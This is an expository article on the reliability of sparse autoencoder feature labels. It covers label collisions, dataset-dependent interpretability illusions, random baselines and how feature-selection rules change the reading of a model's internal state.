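Take a made-up dictionary of eight features. Six carry the label "plural nouns", one carries "she" and one carries "French text". Picking out one feature among eight takes $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. The labels leave open

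$$H(F \mid A) = \tfrac{6}{8}\log_2 6 + \tfrac{1}{8}\log_2 1 + \tfrac{1}{8}\log_2 1 = 1.94 \text{ bits}$$

so they supply 1.06 bits, about a third of what the reader would need. Spreading the three labels more evenly, over three, three and two features, would raise this to 1.56 bits. Three labels can never supply more than $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits, however well someone chooses them.

In this dictionary, the average group size per label is 8/3, or about 2.7 features. Six of the eight features share one label, so the average group size for a randomly chosen feature is (6 × 6 + 1 + 1)/8 = 4.75. The second average is closer to a reader's situation, because labels shared by more features appear more often in a list of features.

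### The 101 features labeled "plural nouns"

McCann applied the measure to labels that people wrote for *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025). That paper looked for SAE features that influence a model's output, mainly on subject-verb agreement, such as whether the model continues with "is" or "are". The labels average three words and cover features from two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M.

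| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Labeled features | 722 |
| Distinct labels | 235 |
| Features that share their label with at least one other | 593 (82.1%) |
| Features that share their label with at least nine others | 291 (40.3%) |
| Features labeled "plural nouns" | 101 |
| Information needed to identify a feature | 9.50 bits |
| Information the label supplies | 6.65 bits (70.0%) |

The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven equally likely features. This is an average, and the range is wide: 129 features have a label to themselves, while 101 share the label "plural nouns". If people had used all 235 labels equally often, the labels would have supplied 7.88 bits. So 1.62 of the missing bits come from having fewer labels than features, and the other 1.23 come from using some labels much more often than others.

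McCann also reports an average of 3.07, which is easy to misread. It is the number of features per label, 722/235, and it understates the problem in the same way as the 2.7 in the made-up dictionary. McCann lists the sizes of the fifteen largest groups, and these are enough to estimate the average per feature:

$$\frac{101^2 + 36^2 + 25^2 + 2\cdot 19^2 + 3\cdot 18^2 + 14^2 + 13^2 + 10^2 + 3\cdot 9^2 + 8^2}{722} = \frac{14{,}588}{722} \approx 20.2$$

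The other 220 labels add between one and two to this figure, so a random feature belongs, on average, to a group of about 22. The "plural nouns" group accounts for 14 of the 22. The median feature shares its label with fewer features, somewhere between one and eight others.

McCann reports 470 labeled features for Gemma and 277 for Pythia. Removing the one duplicated entry McCann mentions should leave 746, but the analysis uses 722, and McCann does not explain the other 24. They are too few to change the result, because even if each had a unique label, 79.5% of the features would still share a label with another feature.

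The people who wrote the labels often knew more than they put in them. In a separate notes field, they recorded that some "plural nouns" features were active in "algebra contexts", others in "scientific contexts" or in "multiple languages", and that some predicted particular words such as "are". Readers who see only the label miss these distinctions. Only 70 features have such a note, and 39 of those notes contain a qualification such as "mostly" or "except".

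### Why a prediction score misses collisions

Tests of whether a label predicts activation usually cover one feature at a time. Suppose someone tests the label "legal text" on a feature that activates on patents, using four activating and four inactive passages, as in *Beyond Token Scale* (2026). The language model picks out all four patents, so the label gets a perfect score. The same label then gets a perfect score on a feature that activates on contracts, tested with four contracts. Neither test shows that the label also fits the other feature.

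McCann states as a proposition that two features with the same label must get the same score if the same test passages activate them, because a score of this kind depends only on the label and the record of which passages activate the feature. McCann calls this trivial in form and admits that exactly matching records are a strong condition, but expects features with the same label to have similar records and therefore similar scores.

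The proposition is correct, but it covers fewer cases than the paper's argument needs. If a label had perfect recall and precision for two features, both would be active on exactly the same texts. So if two features share a label but are active on different texts, the label is inaccurate for at least one of them, and a thorough test would show this. For example, a test that included contracts would show that "legal text" is too broad for the patents feature. Most prediction scores miss both these collisions and overly broad labels because they use only a few random inactive passages. McCann presents collision as independent of the known faults in scoring, which is true for features that are active on the same texts. For other features, collision results largely from labels that are too broad.

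McCann's proposed remedy, discrimination scoring, tests a label against the features most likely to be confused with its own:

1. Record which texts in a large collection activate each feature.
2. For feature $f$, find the $k$ features whose active texts overlap most with its own. The measure is the Jaccard similarity, the number of texts that activate both features divided by the number that activate either.
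3. For each of these neighbors $g$, draw pairs of texts. One text, $t^+$, activates $f$ but not $g$, and the other, $t^-$, activates $g$ but not $f$.
4. Give a language model the label of $f$ and ask how likely each text is to activate the feature.
5. Count how often $t^+$ gets the higher probability, and average over the neighbors.

Written as a formula, with $J(t, E(f))$ for the probability that the model assigns to text $t$ given the label $E(f)$, the score is

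$$S_{\text{disc}}(f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} \Pr\big[\,J(t^+, E(f)) > J(t^-, E(f))\,\big]$$

The label "legal text" fits a patent and a contract equally well, so the model's score for this pair of features would be about 0.5, no better than guessing. With the label "patents", it would be close to 1. McCann suggests eight neighbors and four pairs for each, which makes 64 judgments per label.

McCann reports no discrimination scores for real features, so nobody can yet say how well labels would do. The method also cannot test two features that are active on exactly the same texts, because no text activates one without the other and so there are no pairs to draw. The proposition is about such features. Only their location in the model or their effects on the output could distinguish them.

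A correction that takes less work is to divide a label's ordinary score by the number of features that share the label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would fall to 0.009. The correction depends entirely on wording, since renaming one of the features "nouns in the plural" would restore that feature's score to 0.95.

Comparing features in pairs can also expose faults in labels even when the labels differ. An expert who worked with Kim and colleagues compared two neighboring features. One was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and the other only on "state". Each label was faithful to its own examples, but the first feature appeared to skip "state", an exception that a reader would not expect from its label. Three experts classified 57, 18 and 42 of the SAE's 16,384 features, respectively, as arbitrary splits of this kind. The true number may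 be higher, because the experts caught only 23% to 44% of the cases in a reference set that one of the researchers had prepared with a language model's help.

Whether two features get the same label also depends on the evidence used to write the labels. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes two features of the small model Pythia 160M, one active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose" and "'s". In the paper's sample, the features were active 316 and 57 times, and both were active at once only seven times. But steering the model with each feature in turn raised the score of the word "aim" by a similar amount (0.56 and 0.61), and the features' overall effects were nearly parallel. Labels written from activating texts would therefore distinguish the two features, while labels written from their effects would probably be the same.

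### Location, grammar and longer labels

McCann's figures apply to a reader who sees only the label, but many displays show more. On Neuronpedia, the page for a feature labeled "mentions of annotations and related terms in coding contexts" also gives the model (Gemma 2 2B), the layer, the feature's number and a list of similar features. Neuronpedia also has a similar feature from Pythia 70M, labeled "references to annotations and the process of annotating". If someone shortened both labels to "annotations", they would be identical, but a reader who could see the model names could still tell the features apart.

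Pooling the two models makes little difference. The labels supply 61.8% of the information needed to single out one of Gemma's 470 features, and 80.9% for Pythia's 277. About 3.4 and 1.5 bits are still missing, or 2.7 on average across all features, compared with 2.85 for the pooled data.

Knowing the layer and component helps much more. The "plural nouns" features are spread over 18 locations. (McCann's text calls these layers, but the table counts combinations of a layer and a component, such as the attention output.) The fifteen most common labels cover 326 features, and a random one shares its label with about 44 others. If each label's features were spread evenly over its locations, and if the table counts the two models' layers separately, only about three others would share both label and location. Real features are less evenly spread, so the true number is higher. For some labels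 the location doesn't help, because all ten features labeled "she" are in the same location, and so are all nine labeled "he".

The sample makes repeated labels more likely. Marks and colleagues were studying subject-verb agreement, so they found many features for singular and plural. The fifteen most common labels all concern grammatical number or the pronouns "she" and "he". They also sorted the labeled features into groups by function, and repeated labels may make that easier. A random sample of 722 features would probably have more varied labels. On the other hand, people labeled only a small part of each dictionary. Identifying one feature among 16,384 takes 14 bits, and some of the unlabeled features would presumably also fit the label "plural nouns".

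It is less clear whether labels written by language models collide as often. McCann expects them to do worse than human labels, because the models see fewer examples and the usual scores don't penalize a label that fits several features. But this is a prediction in a single-author preprint, and McCann ran no labeling pipeline. Machine-written labels are often longer (the two Neuronpedia labels have nine and eight words), so they are less likely to match word for word, which is the only kind of collision McCann counts. That method treats "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) as different labels, though few readers would see a difference. Counting only exact matches could therefore make machine-written labels look much more distinctive than they are.

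Zhang and Wang offer indirect evidence on machine-written labels. Features with more similar directions tended to have more similar explanations, with a rank correlation of 0.42. In the median SAE, the quarter of features that accounted for the most activation had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature. Lists usually show the most active features, so shared labels may be more common in a list than in the dictionary as a whole. However, the study measured directions and did not count shared labels.

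### When it matters which feature was active

Often a reader needs to know only what kind of feature was active. If "plural nouns" appears in a list, the reader can infer that the text contains a plural noun, whichever of the 101 features was active, provided the label is accurate for each of them. Marks and colleagues used this kind of knowledge to repair a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and had learned to rely on gender. They switched off the features that a person judged irrelevant to the task, and the classifier then did as well as one trained on balanced data. The person had to recognize that a feature was about gender, but didn't need to know which of several "she" features it was.

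Retraining an SAE can also change which features it learns. In a synthetic experiment, *Position* (2025) trained SAEs with 160 features on data that had only 40 true ones. The SAEs learned several good versions of each true feature, and different training runs tended to produce different versions. After retraining, "the plural nouns feature" might have no single match, although features of that kind would still exist.

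Shared labels matter when the reader wants to know something narrower than the label. Of two features labeled "plural nouns", one might be specific to algebra and the other to scientific writing, and a reader who knew this could infer a good deal about a passage where both are active. Zhang and colleagues found that pairs of features in Gemma 2 2B sometimes narrow each other down. For example, a feature for ancient names and another for outdated words were both active on "ancient" and "fossil". A simple description fitted such overlaps well in 31% of cases. But if both features have the same label, the reader sees only one description repeated and has nothing to combine it with.

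Shared labels matter most when someone compares lists or makes a claim about how the model works. If "plural nouns" appears in the lists for two different texts, the model may have used two features that have little in common. McCann suggests reading a statement such as "the model uses a plural-noun feature to choose the verb" as "the model uses one of the features with that label". A researcher who wanted to repeat the experiment would need the feature's number and location, since another feature with the same label might not affect the verb. If switching off one "plural nouns" feature has no effect, up to a hundred others could still be affecting the verb.

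## How the examples behind a label shape it

The person or language model that writes a label sees very little of what the feature does. Paulo and colleagues showed their label writer 40 snippets totaling 1,280 tokens. Other researchers show fewer snippets and pick only those with the highest activations. The sample also comes from a single collection of texts, the probe dataset. A label can fit every example in such a sample and still be wrong about most of the feature's activity.

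The probe dataset also determines which features can get a label. Paulo and colleagues found that, on ten million tokens of web text, 15% of the features in a large SAE for Gemma 2 9B were never active and 30% were active at most 200 times. On the Pile, which is closer to the training data, these figures fell to 1% and 15%.

Extreme examples can also differ in kind from typical ones. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, retell Huszár's example of a neuron that detects images of random noise, like television static. A program that searches for the input that activates this neuron most strongly may produce a plain gray square, because gray is at the center of the range of noise images. Someone who saw only the square would label the neuron "gray". Real examples from a dataset can't mislead in quite this way, but Leavitt and Morcos warn that people inspecting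 examples can see what they already had in mind, as in a Rorschach test.

### Three labels for one neuron

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how convincing a wrong label can be. They used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to turn each of 624,712 sentences into a vector of 768 numbers, taken from the last layer, and treated each number as the activation of one neuron. The sentences came from four sources: questions on the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each source, the researchers looked at the ten sentences that activated a neuron most.

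These are some of the top sentences for neuron 221, with the label that each source suggests:

| Source | Example | Natural label |
|---|---|---|
| Quora | A question about the meaning of Eric Clapton's song "Angel" | Meanings of songs |
| Wikipedia passages | A sentence beginning "On 16 June 2006", about plans for a football stadium | Dated events |
| Novels | A man takes a walkie-talkie out of his coat | Taking out an object |

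Someone who had seen only one source would have had good reason to trust its label. The researchers report that neuron 221 is not unusual, as they found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four sources.

### The same patterns in random directions

Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested whether each pattern reflects something about the neuron, even if only for one kind of text. They ranked the sentences along random directions, which mix all 768 neurons in arbitrary proportions. There is no reason to expect BERT to use such a direction for anything.

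Two members of the team judged each set of ten sentences. They knew the source, but not whether the sentences were the top ones for a neuron, the top ones for a random direction, or a random selection.

| Sentences shown | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
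| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The annotators rarely found patterns in random sentences, so they were not just seeing patterns everywhere. The top sentences did have something in common, and a typical pattern covered about seven of the ten. But this was just as true of random directions, so a clear pattern in the top examples is no evidence that the model treats the direction as a unit.

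In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that the study gives no confidence intervals. If we treat the sets as independent, the 95% intervals are about 61–91% for neurons, 66–91% for random directions and 6–31% for random sentences. So neurons might produce patterns somewhat more or less often than random directions, but chance can't explain why both produce them more often than random sentences do.

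This evidence is about people who write labels from examples. People who read only the labels are in a worse position, because they see a confidently worded phrase without the sentences it was based on.

Part of the explanation is geometric. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest out in any direction are often close to each other and share a topic. Similarly, the houses furthest northwest in a city are probably in one neighborhood and may look alike, even though nobody planned the city around "northwest". The four sources also occupy different regions of the space, so the sentences furthest out in the same direction tend to share a different topic in each source.

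A few unusual sentences also appear repeatedly among the top examples. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 1% or 10% of sentences. Annotators also differed in how many patterns they found. Some averaged fewer than 0.6 per direction, while one averaged 1.6.

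Some of BERT's neurons do track the same property in all four sources, so the control does not show that the neurons are meaningless. Bolukbasi and colleagues also counted how often 915 common tokens occurred at five levels of each neuron's activation. Within a single source, a token's frequency rose or fell steadily with activation for 23–30% of neuron-token pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. For 1.9% of pairs it did so in all four sources, which would almost never happen by chance. But the tokens involved are mostly ones like "can" and "is", which nobody would pick out as the theme of ten sentences.

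The study also did not change any neuron's activation, so we can't tell whether BERT uses neuron 221 for anything. The result also may not apply to SAE features. A BERT neuron has some activation value for every sentence, while an SAE feature is inactive on most text, which might make its top examples more representative.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. Doing so caught the bad labels for neuron 221. But pooling the datasets and taking the top examples would often fail. In 62% of the comparisons between two sources, all ten top activations in one were higher than all ten in the other, so a pooled top ten would have come entirely from one source. The label writer needs to see examples from each source separately.

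### Pool table or horse

Perhaps a stricter procedure, with no person looking for patterns, would depend less on the data. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested this with Network Dissection, the method that compares a neuron's activations with objects that people have marked in images. They labeled 123 neurons of a model that recognizes scenes, once with a photo collection called ADE20k and once with another called Pascal. For 60 of the neurons, the two labels were very different. Here are three of those neurons and one for which the labels agreed, with each label's overlap score:

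| Neuron | Label from Pascal | Label from ADE20k |
|---|---|---|
| 239 | horse (0.171) | pool table (0.069) |
| 384 | bicycle (0.201) | washer (0.043) |
| 257 | bus (0.279) | tent (0.042) |
| 386 | bus (0.200) | autobus (0.067) |

The neurons might be polysemantic, so that neuron 239 responds to both pool tables and horses, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the label from one collection usually scored below the method's acceptance threshold of 0.04 on the other collection.

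Some of these labels were weak from the start. "Tent" passed the threshold by 0.002, but a reader who sees only the word can't know that. The image collections also differ in content. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images, so a label such as "dog" has far more chances to match a neuron when the images come from Pascal.

The examples matter even when researchers choose the concept in advance. The study also used TCAV, which starts from a concept such as "ceiling" and finds the direction in the model that best separates images with it from images without it. For 32 concepts, the researchers compared the directions from the two collections using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average was only 0.078, although each direction separated the images in its own collection well. Two researchers using different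 collections could therefore give the label "ceiling" to almost unrelated directions.

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using probe data that resembles the model's training data. This is sensible for a model trained on images of scenes, but a large language model is trained on almost every kind of text, and a person reading its feature labels is usually interested in one kind. Someone who studies chat transcripts may get more use from labels written from chat transcripts.

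There is some evidence that the examples used to write a label affect how useful it is. Jiang and colleagues used SAE features to search for documents with a given property, such as a hesitant tone, by matching the search phrase to the features' labels. When they relabeled all the features using the Pile and a collection of chats, the search improved on datasets similar to those two. The relabeling may also have improved the labels in other ways, but the gain on similar data suggests that the choice of data mattered. The test measured how useful the labels were to a search program, so it doesn't show that human readers would benefit.

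### How stable SAE labels are

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, looked at the same problem in SAEs. They took about 250 features from each of two language models, Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B, and had a language model write labels and score them. They then changed one part of the procedure at a time and measured how far each feature kept its score, using the intraclass correlation

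$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance due to lasting differences between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in the scores of the same feature. An ICC of 1 means that every feature keeps its score. An ICC near 0 means that a feature's score under one condition tells us almost nothing about its score under another. These are the results for the most stable of their four scoring methods, in which a language model uses the label to pick out activating passages:

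| What changed | Pythia 160M | Apertus 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text collection (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or GitHub code) | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Random draw of examples from one collection | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Language model that wrote the label | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The choice of examples mattered much more than the choice of writer. Some differences in score between collections are expected, since a feature for program code should score differently on Wikipedia. But scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections, and between random draws from the same collection. The averages hid this instability. On Pythia, the mean score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across the four collections while the scores of individual features moved up and down.

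It's harder to say how much the labels themselves changed. Automatic similarity measures rated the labels as very similar under all conditions, which suggests that SAE labels do not usually change to an unrelated subject, such as from songs to stadiums. However, these measures tend to give high scores to any two short descriptions in the same style, so a change from "patents" to "contracts" might barely affect the score. Drawing new examples probably also changed the passages used for scoring, so some of the instability may come from the test rather than the labels.

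### Plausible labels for nearly random features

The random-direction control has a modern counterpart for SAEs. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs in which some parts had to keep their random starting values. An SAE has two main parts: the encoder, which decides when each feature is active, and the decoder, which holds the features' directions. The researchers made three restricted versions:

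- The "frozen decoder" version never changes its random directions.
- The "soft-frozen decoder" version can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- The "frozen encoder" version keeps random encoder weights, and learns only the activation thresholds and the directions.

For each SAE, GPT-4o-mini labeled 200 random features from up to 15 top-activating passages each. It then used each label to sort 100 passages, half of which activated the feature. The study's summary scores were 0.90 for ordinary SAEs and 0.87 for the restricted ones. Some labels for the restricted SAEs' features would also look natural in a list, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities".

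The features were less random than these figures suggest. The soft-frozen version came closest to an ordinary SAE, at 0.88 compared with 0.90. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, which can give it a similarity of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to its original one. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen version could also train its encoder freely, so it could still learn when each feature should be active, which is what the labels describe. Shi and colleagues similarly point out that the parts left unfrozen still receive training.

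The frozen encoder is the closest equivalent to BERT's random directions, because chance determines what its features respond to. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 on a test where guessing would give 0.5, so training the encoder makes features much easier to label. But the 30% still matter, because their labels would look as trustworthy in a list as any others.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the language model instead of the SAE. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights, and in many settings the labels scored about as well as those for trained models. Even a random network turns different words into different vectors, so an SAE can find a feature that responds to certain words, and a label writer can describe it correctly. Such a label can be true of the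 text without describing anything the model has learned.

The difference between trained and random models shows up when a property can't be read directly from the text. Shi and colleagues describe a study of a model trained on chess moves, in which researchers used SAE features to reconstruct the board position. The best SAEs for the trained model scored 0.85, and SAEs for a random model scored 0.01. If a label such as "knight attacks queen" passed a test like this, it would be better evidence of learned structure than a label such as "measurements and quantities".

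A plausible label is therefore better evidence about the text than about the model. If "measurements and quantities" appears in a list, the text probably mentions measurements, but the reader can't conclude that the model has learned a separate unit for measurements, or that it uses one. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. Like Heap and colleagues, they recommend routinely comparing label scores with a random baseline.

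Testing a feature's effects can also help, though not always. In one editing test, Korznikov and colleagues found that restricted and ordinary SAEs performed about equally well (0.73 and 0.72). But Shi and colleagues cite another study, which examined how GPT-2 identifies the person in a sentence who receives something. In that study, an SAE with a frozen decoder was markedly worse at controlling the model's answer than a trained one.

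### Choosing better examples

If top examples are unrepresentative, one remedy is to show the label writer weaker ones too. Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing examples. Labels written only from top examples were often concise and specific, but did not describe the rest of the feature's activity. Labels written from a random sample of activating texts covered more of that activity, but sometimes described the top examples less well. Labels written from examples spread over ten bands of activation strength could be too broad to be informative.

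The invented "legal text" feature was active on 40 legal passages and 10 others. Suppose its ten strongest activations are all on patents. A writer who sees only those will choose the label "patent claims". A random sample of ten would contain about eight legal passages and two others, and a writer who saw it might choose "legal text". A writer who tried to include the two exceptions might choose "formal writing", which covers all ten passages but tells the reader little.

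A wider sample is especially useful for lists of active features, because the features listed are often far below their maximum activation. On the word "growing" in *Moby-Dick*, three of the four active features were at 8–15% of their maximum. Labels based only on top examples would describe these features at much stronger activations. Kim and colleagues now take five examples from each of four bands of activation strength. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the activation range, a reasonable compromise that should preserve the specific meaning while showing weaker cases. Neither study compares its labels with those from other mixtures of examples.

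Another remedy is to show the label writer texts on which the feature is inactive, as Jiang and colleagues do with ten random ones. As in scoring, however, a few random texts rarely include near misses, such as contracts when the feature responds only to patents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore also uses harder examples, in which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. It uses them only to test finished labels. They would probably help the label writer too, but the argument for contrasting examples is still based more on common sense than on experiments comparing labels written with and without them.

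The remaining remedy is to treat the label as a prediction and test it on new texts. Leavitt and Morcos argued more generally that intuitions from examples are a good starting point, but that researchers should turn them into hypotheses that data could refute. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* applies this approach to labels. Two language models write labels from one set of articles, and each tests the other's labels on a second set. Each set has about 500,000 tokens.

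Testing a label on new texts can reveal that it fits only its original examples, but the new texts need to differ from the old ones in the right way. The label "meanings of songs" for neuron 221 failed when Bolukbasi's team tested it on Wikipedia, but it might well have passed if they had used more questions from Quora.

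## How the choice of features changes the reading

Even if every label in a dictionary were accurate and unique, a reader would see only a handful of them. A selection rule scores each active feature, and the display shows the k features with the highest scores. Two displays of the same internal state can therefore have no label in common if they use different rules.

The usual rules differ in what a place on the list means:

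| Selection rule | What a place on the list means | What the reader can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activation | The feature is strongly active | Weakly active features that matter for the answer |
| Activation above its usual level | The feature is more active than it normally is | Features that are always active, however important |
| Effect on the output | Switching the feature off changes a chosen output | Anything the model registers but doesn't use for that output |
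| Difference between two inputs or models | The feature's activation differs between them | Everything the two have in common |
| Choice by the researcher | Someone thought the feature was relevant | Anything that person wasn't looking for |

The simplest rule is to rank features by raw activation, as the display in *Pando* does. This is sensible because SAE directions usually have a length of one, so a feature's activation is also the length of its contribution to the activation vector. But some features are strongly active on almost any text, so they take up places on almost every list.

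Subtracting each feature's average activation over a large body of text lowers the rank of features that are usually active. The ranking then depends on that text, since a feature for loans is unusual in a novel but ordinary in a bank's correspondence. A ranking by effect also depends on which output researchers measure. Marks and colleagues looked for features that affect verb agreement, and these may have no effect on other tasks. Comparing two models requires features that correspond to each other, for instance from one SAE that fits both. Researchers can also ignore the ranking and show whatever interests them, as users of the Jacobian lens do when they pin words.

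### One sentence, several lists

Suppose six features are active at the end of the sentence "She sat by the bank, waiting for the loan officer". Someone then asks the model whether "bank" means a financial institution or the side of a river. A feature's effect is how much it raises the score of "institution" relative to "river", so a negative effect favors "river". All the numbers are invented.

| Feature | Activation | Usual level | Excess | Effect |
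|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Female pronoun | 7 | 3 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Seated posture | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.1 |
| Waiting | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Lending | 3 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Riverside | 2 | 0.1 | 1.9 | −0.9 |

The top three features by raw activation are "past tense", "female pronoun" and "seated posture". A reader who sees only these labels would conclude that a woman was sitting somewhere. They would not know that the sentence mentions a bank, and might think that the model represented little beyond the grammar.

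The top three features by excess over their usual level are "seated posture", "female pronoun" and "lending". A reader would now picture a woman sitting in a bank, perhaps applying for a loan. This is a good guess about the sentence, but the list leaves out "riverside", so the model looks more certain than it is.

Ranking the features by the absolute size of their effect gives "lending", "riverside" and "waiting", a list that shares no label with the one by raw activation. None of these labels refers to the woman, since her sex has little to do with the meaning of "bank". A reader who sees the sign of each effect would correctly conclude that the model is weighing two meanings of "bank" and leaning towards the financial one. Without the signs, the same reader might imagine someone waiting by a river to borrow money.

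Every label is accurate in all three lists, and the state of the model is the same. Only the rule has changed.

Small changes within a rule also matter. "Above its usual level" could mean activation divided by the usual level rather than activation minus it. "Riverside" would then go from fifth place to first, with a ratio of 2/0.1 = 20, ahead of "lending" at 15 and "seated posture" at 10, and the reader would picture someone sitting on a riverbank. When the usual level is close to zero, a small change in it can change the ratio a lot. If the usual level of "riverside" were 0.2, its ratio would fall from 20 to 10, while its excess would fall only from 1.9 to 1.8. Ranking by signed effect instead of absolute effect would replace "riverside", the only feature that counts against the model's answer, with "female pronoun".

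A comparison with "She sat by the bank, waiting for the ferry" would give another list. The features for past tense, the pronoun, sitting and waiting would mostly cancel out, leaving "lending" and "riverside". This list would describe the difference between the two sentences well, but would be a poor description of either one.

The number of features listed also changes the reading. The top three by activation account for 70% of the activation (21 of 30 units) but only 12% of the absolute effect (0.4 of 3.4 units). The list would need five entries to include "lending". Readers also can't tell whether a feature missing from a list of three was inactive or ranked fourth or lower.

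A published list can also combine features chosen by different rules. *Follow the Features* (2026), which uses SAE features to reduce the data needed for instruction tuning, lists five features. The first four are the highest ranked, but the method picks the fifth for diversity, so a reader who assumed the list was a simple top five would misjudge the last entry. Three of the first four had no activation records on Neuronpedia, so nobody could check a label against examples, and one of those three had no label. For the remaining feature, the examples did not clearly fit the label. The same four features ranked highest in two sets of experiments with different models and data, so a ranking can be repeatable even when readers can learn very little from its labels.

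### Features that change and features that count

A feature's activation can change a lot without having much effect, and a feature that could have a large effect may not change at all. Mei and Ma (2026) study both cases in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* by changing a prompt's surroundings or surface while keeping the request the same. For example, they add an irrelevant sentence, put the prompt in a formatted wrapper or alter the punctuation.

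They select features that change consistently across variants of a prompt. For each feature, they subtract its activation on the original prompt from its activation on each variant, and average the absolute differences. They keep only features that change on most variants and nearly always in the same direction. With five variants and both thresholds at 0.8, a feature must change in the same direction on at least four. From the features that remain, they list those with the largest average change.

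In tests on 1,000 prompts with 27 SAEs from eight language models, added context and wrappers produced larger recurring changes in every SAE than small edits to wording or punctuation. So the same text may produce a noticeably different list of features inside a chat message than it does alone. The changes were also fairly predictable. On new variants, the selected features moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for random features from the same pool of candidates.

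To measure effects, Mei and Ma trained simple classifiers that judge whether a prompt is safe from a weighted sum of its SAE features. In such a classifier, a feature's contribution to a change in the score is exactly

$$\text{contribution} = \text{weight} \times \text{change in activation}$$

A list of the features with the largest weights would show what the classifier is most sensitive to, but a feature with a large weight contributes nothing if its activation doesn't change. The features that Mei and Ma chose by recurring change contributed about twice as much on average as those with the largest weights, even though their rule did not use the weights.

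Lists of up to 20 features chosen by recurring change still covered only 43% of the total absolute contribution in the small model Gemma 3 4B, and 56% in Llama 3.1 8B. These figures are for a classifier attached to the model, not the model's own answers, which depend on features in more complex ways.

### Sets of features that change under small edits

Readers who compare two lists of labels usually assume that if a label is missing from the second, the model no longer registers what it stands for. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested a simple version of this assumption: a yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the features active on "shovel" should remain active in "yellow shovel", with some features for yellow added.

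They put 200 nouns into the sentence "This is a …", and added up to five adjectives before each noun. They recorded the active features only on the noun itself, and computed the share that the adjectives switched off:

$$R = \frac{\text{features active on the noun alone but not with the adjectives}}{\text{features active on the noun alone}}$$

If "shovel" activates 50 features and 15 of them are inactive in "yellow shovel", $R$ is 30%. Measured values of $R$ were typically between 20% and 60%. They rose with the number of adjectives, and often in later layers too.

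Feature absorption, in which a more specific feature takes over from a general one, does not fully explain the loss, because SAEs designed to reduce absorption showed much the same pattern. Bolik and colleagues think interference between the adjective's features and the noun's is also too weak to explain the size of the loss. The instability is not inevitable, since in a toy model with known features, a large enough SAE preserved the old features when new ones appeared.

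In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active earlier in the model's processing. At the point where they disappeared, most had values near zero on the noun, and few had strongly negative values. They seem to have faded after use rather than been actively suppressed. A label can therefore be missing from one layer's list even though the model has already used the feature. This doesn't explain every loss, since many of the lost features had never been active earlier.

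Bolik and colleagues also measured how many active features two words share. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, but the overlap between each bird's features and those of "bird" had almost no correlation with people's typicality ratings. The overlap tracked the model's own measure of similarity much better. A reader who counts the labels that two lists share may therefore learn something about what the model treats as similar, but not necessarily about what a person would.

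The study counts every active feature equally, however weak. The strongest features may be more likely than the rest to stay active when an adjective is added. If so, a list of the top five would change less than these rates suggest.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence on cut-offs in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They paraphrased texts and checked which features stayed active in TopK SAEs, which score all their features and keep only the k highest-scoring ones active. In an SAE for GPT-2, features far above the cut-off dropped out 0.6% of the time, while those closest to it dropped out 94.1% of the time.

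Rare features were affected most, because they tend to be near the cut-off. When k rose from 32 to 128, the chance that a rare feature survived a paraphrase fell from 0.645 to 0.497, although the SAE reconstructed the activation vectors more accurately. This is probably because a larger k includes more features with nearly equal scores, so a small shift can change their order. Changing the dictionary size made little difference.

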